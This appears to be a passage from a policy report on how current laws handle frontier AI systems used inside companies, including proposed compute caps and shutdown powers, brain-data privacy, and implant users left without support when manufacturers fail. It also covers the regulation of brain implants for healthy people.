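California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California's law also requires developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a similar reporting channel in a June draft of a federal bill. But a company can comply with California's law without telling the state how much of its research AI does. Chan and colleagues complain that existing reporting rules either cover this use of AI inadequately or don't specify what companies should measure.

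California may soon go further. Its governor has recommended that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and cap the computing power a company gives to AI that does AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor has promised to follow through, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Inspectors could check computing power more easily than capability, but the state would have to keep lowering the cap as software became more efficient. If efficiency doubled every four and a half months, the starting pace that Chan and colleagues assume, a fixed cap would allow 16 times as much work after 18 months.

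The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. They must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details and lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

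These duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market. A company that plans to do so should manage the risks throughout the model's life, including development. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before that point, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, unless they're essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. If a company in California used a secret model to build the model it later sold in Europe, it could call the secret model a research tool, while the Commission could argue that it was essential to the product. The Act doesn't clearly settle which is right, so Europe's binding rules are weakest for models used inside a company, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

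### Laws on brain data

The rules on brain technology differ in what they protect as well as in whether anyone can enforce them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | What it offers a healthy person with an implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Binding | Brain activity and information from it | Protection in principle |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Voluntary | Medical and consumer neurotechnology | Guidance for governments |
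| Laws in four US states | Binding, with exemptions | Neural data that companies hold | Some control over data |
| MIND Act | Not passed | A federal study of neural data | Nothing directly |
| US device law | Binding | Implants and some headsets | A check on safety and effectiveness |

In October 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that technology respect people's physical and mental integrity. Lawmakers must protect brain activity in particular, and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought an Insight, a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. With the free version of the service, he could not export his recordings, and Emotiv's terms let it keep anonymised data for research even after a customer closed their account.

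On 9 August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled in Girardi's favour. Emotiv argued that it had his consent, but the judges held that research on his brain data required specific consent and that accepting general terms was not enough. They ordered the company to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. The ruling showed that constitutional protection could have practical effects even without a detailed law. But the case concerned a recording device outside the skull, so the court did not have to decide what "mental integrity" means for someone whose implant can change what they feel. Chilean judgments also formally bind only the parties to the case.

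UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against using the technology on children for non-medical purposes and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. It also covers data such as eye movements when companies use them to infer thoughts or feelings. Governments are supposed to report on what they have done about it but don't have to change their laws. The United States, home to Neuralink and Merge Labs, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of this month.

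American states have been more willing to legislate. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's definition of neural data covers only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone, so it might not cover a headset that measured boredom. Connecticut's covers only data from the brain and spinal cord, which excludes data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm. California includes those signals, but mostly lets people limit how companies use sensitive data instead of requiring companies to get consent first.

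The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would instruct the Federal Trade Commission to study the gaps in existing law on brain data and recommend ways to fill them. It would not create national rights over that data. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

### Implants for healthy people

American law already covers implants meant to enhance healthy people. It counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body, even if it treats no disease. To sell a memory implant to healthy people, a company would therefore have to convince the FDA that the implant is reasonably safe and effective. The FDA leaves alone most low-risk wellness products, which can include simple headsets.

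Off-label use is an easier route. Once the FDA has approved an implant for paralysed people, a doctor may legally put it into a healthy person, although the maker may not advertise it for that purpose. The first healthy users could therefore get implants without any regulator deciding whether the benefit justified brain surgery. They would rely for protection on the judgement of surgeons and hospitals, and on the threat of a malpractice suit.

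European law treats some equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull as a high-risk device even when it has no medical purpose, but it is less clear how the rules would apply to a non-medical implant that only reads brain signals. The AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain–machine interfaces as a possible means. The ban could cover an update to such an interface that secretly made users gamble, but probably not one that made them slightly fonder of the manufacturer.

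None of these binding rules would help the 1,000 medical-school candidates who buy an implant only because their rivals have one. Each device could be safe, each candidate could consent, and the manufacturer could keep all their data private. A law against this pressure to buy would have to regulate the exam instead of the device.

### When the manufacturer disappears

Some people have already lost company support for their implants. Second Sight, which made a retinal implant, had stopped supporting it by 2020, leaving more than 350 users with ageing equipment that nobody could properly repair. Autonomic Technologies, whose implant treated severe headaches, closed in 2019 after more than 700 people had received one.

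People who own an implant normally have only a licence to use its software, because the maker keeps the copyright. Since 2015, an exemption to American copyright law has let patients bypass digital locks to read data from their own implants, and a later one covers the repair of medical devices. Officials have to renew these exemptions every three years. The exemptions don't oblige a company to hand over its source code or explain how the program works, and without that help, few patients could find anyone able to fix a fault safely.

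Bankruptcy makes this worse, because creditors want to sell the software for as much as possible, and the buyer might want the patents but have no interest in supporting patients. American bankruptcy law lets a court appoint someone to protect consumers' personal data in some sales, but it has no similar provision for people whose implants depend on the software.

Regulators could require companies to deposit their source code with a third party and to put money aside before implanting anyone. American nuclear operators must already set aside money to dismantle their plants. If removing an implant cost $50,000, a company with 1,000 users would need $50 million. But removal would not have helped the woman who was traumatised by losing her seizure-predicting implant. People like her would need another company to keep the device running, and that company would need the code, the legal right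 to change it and engineers who understood it.
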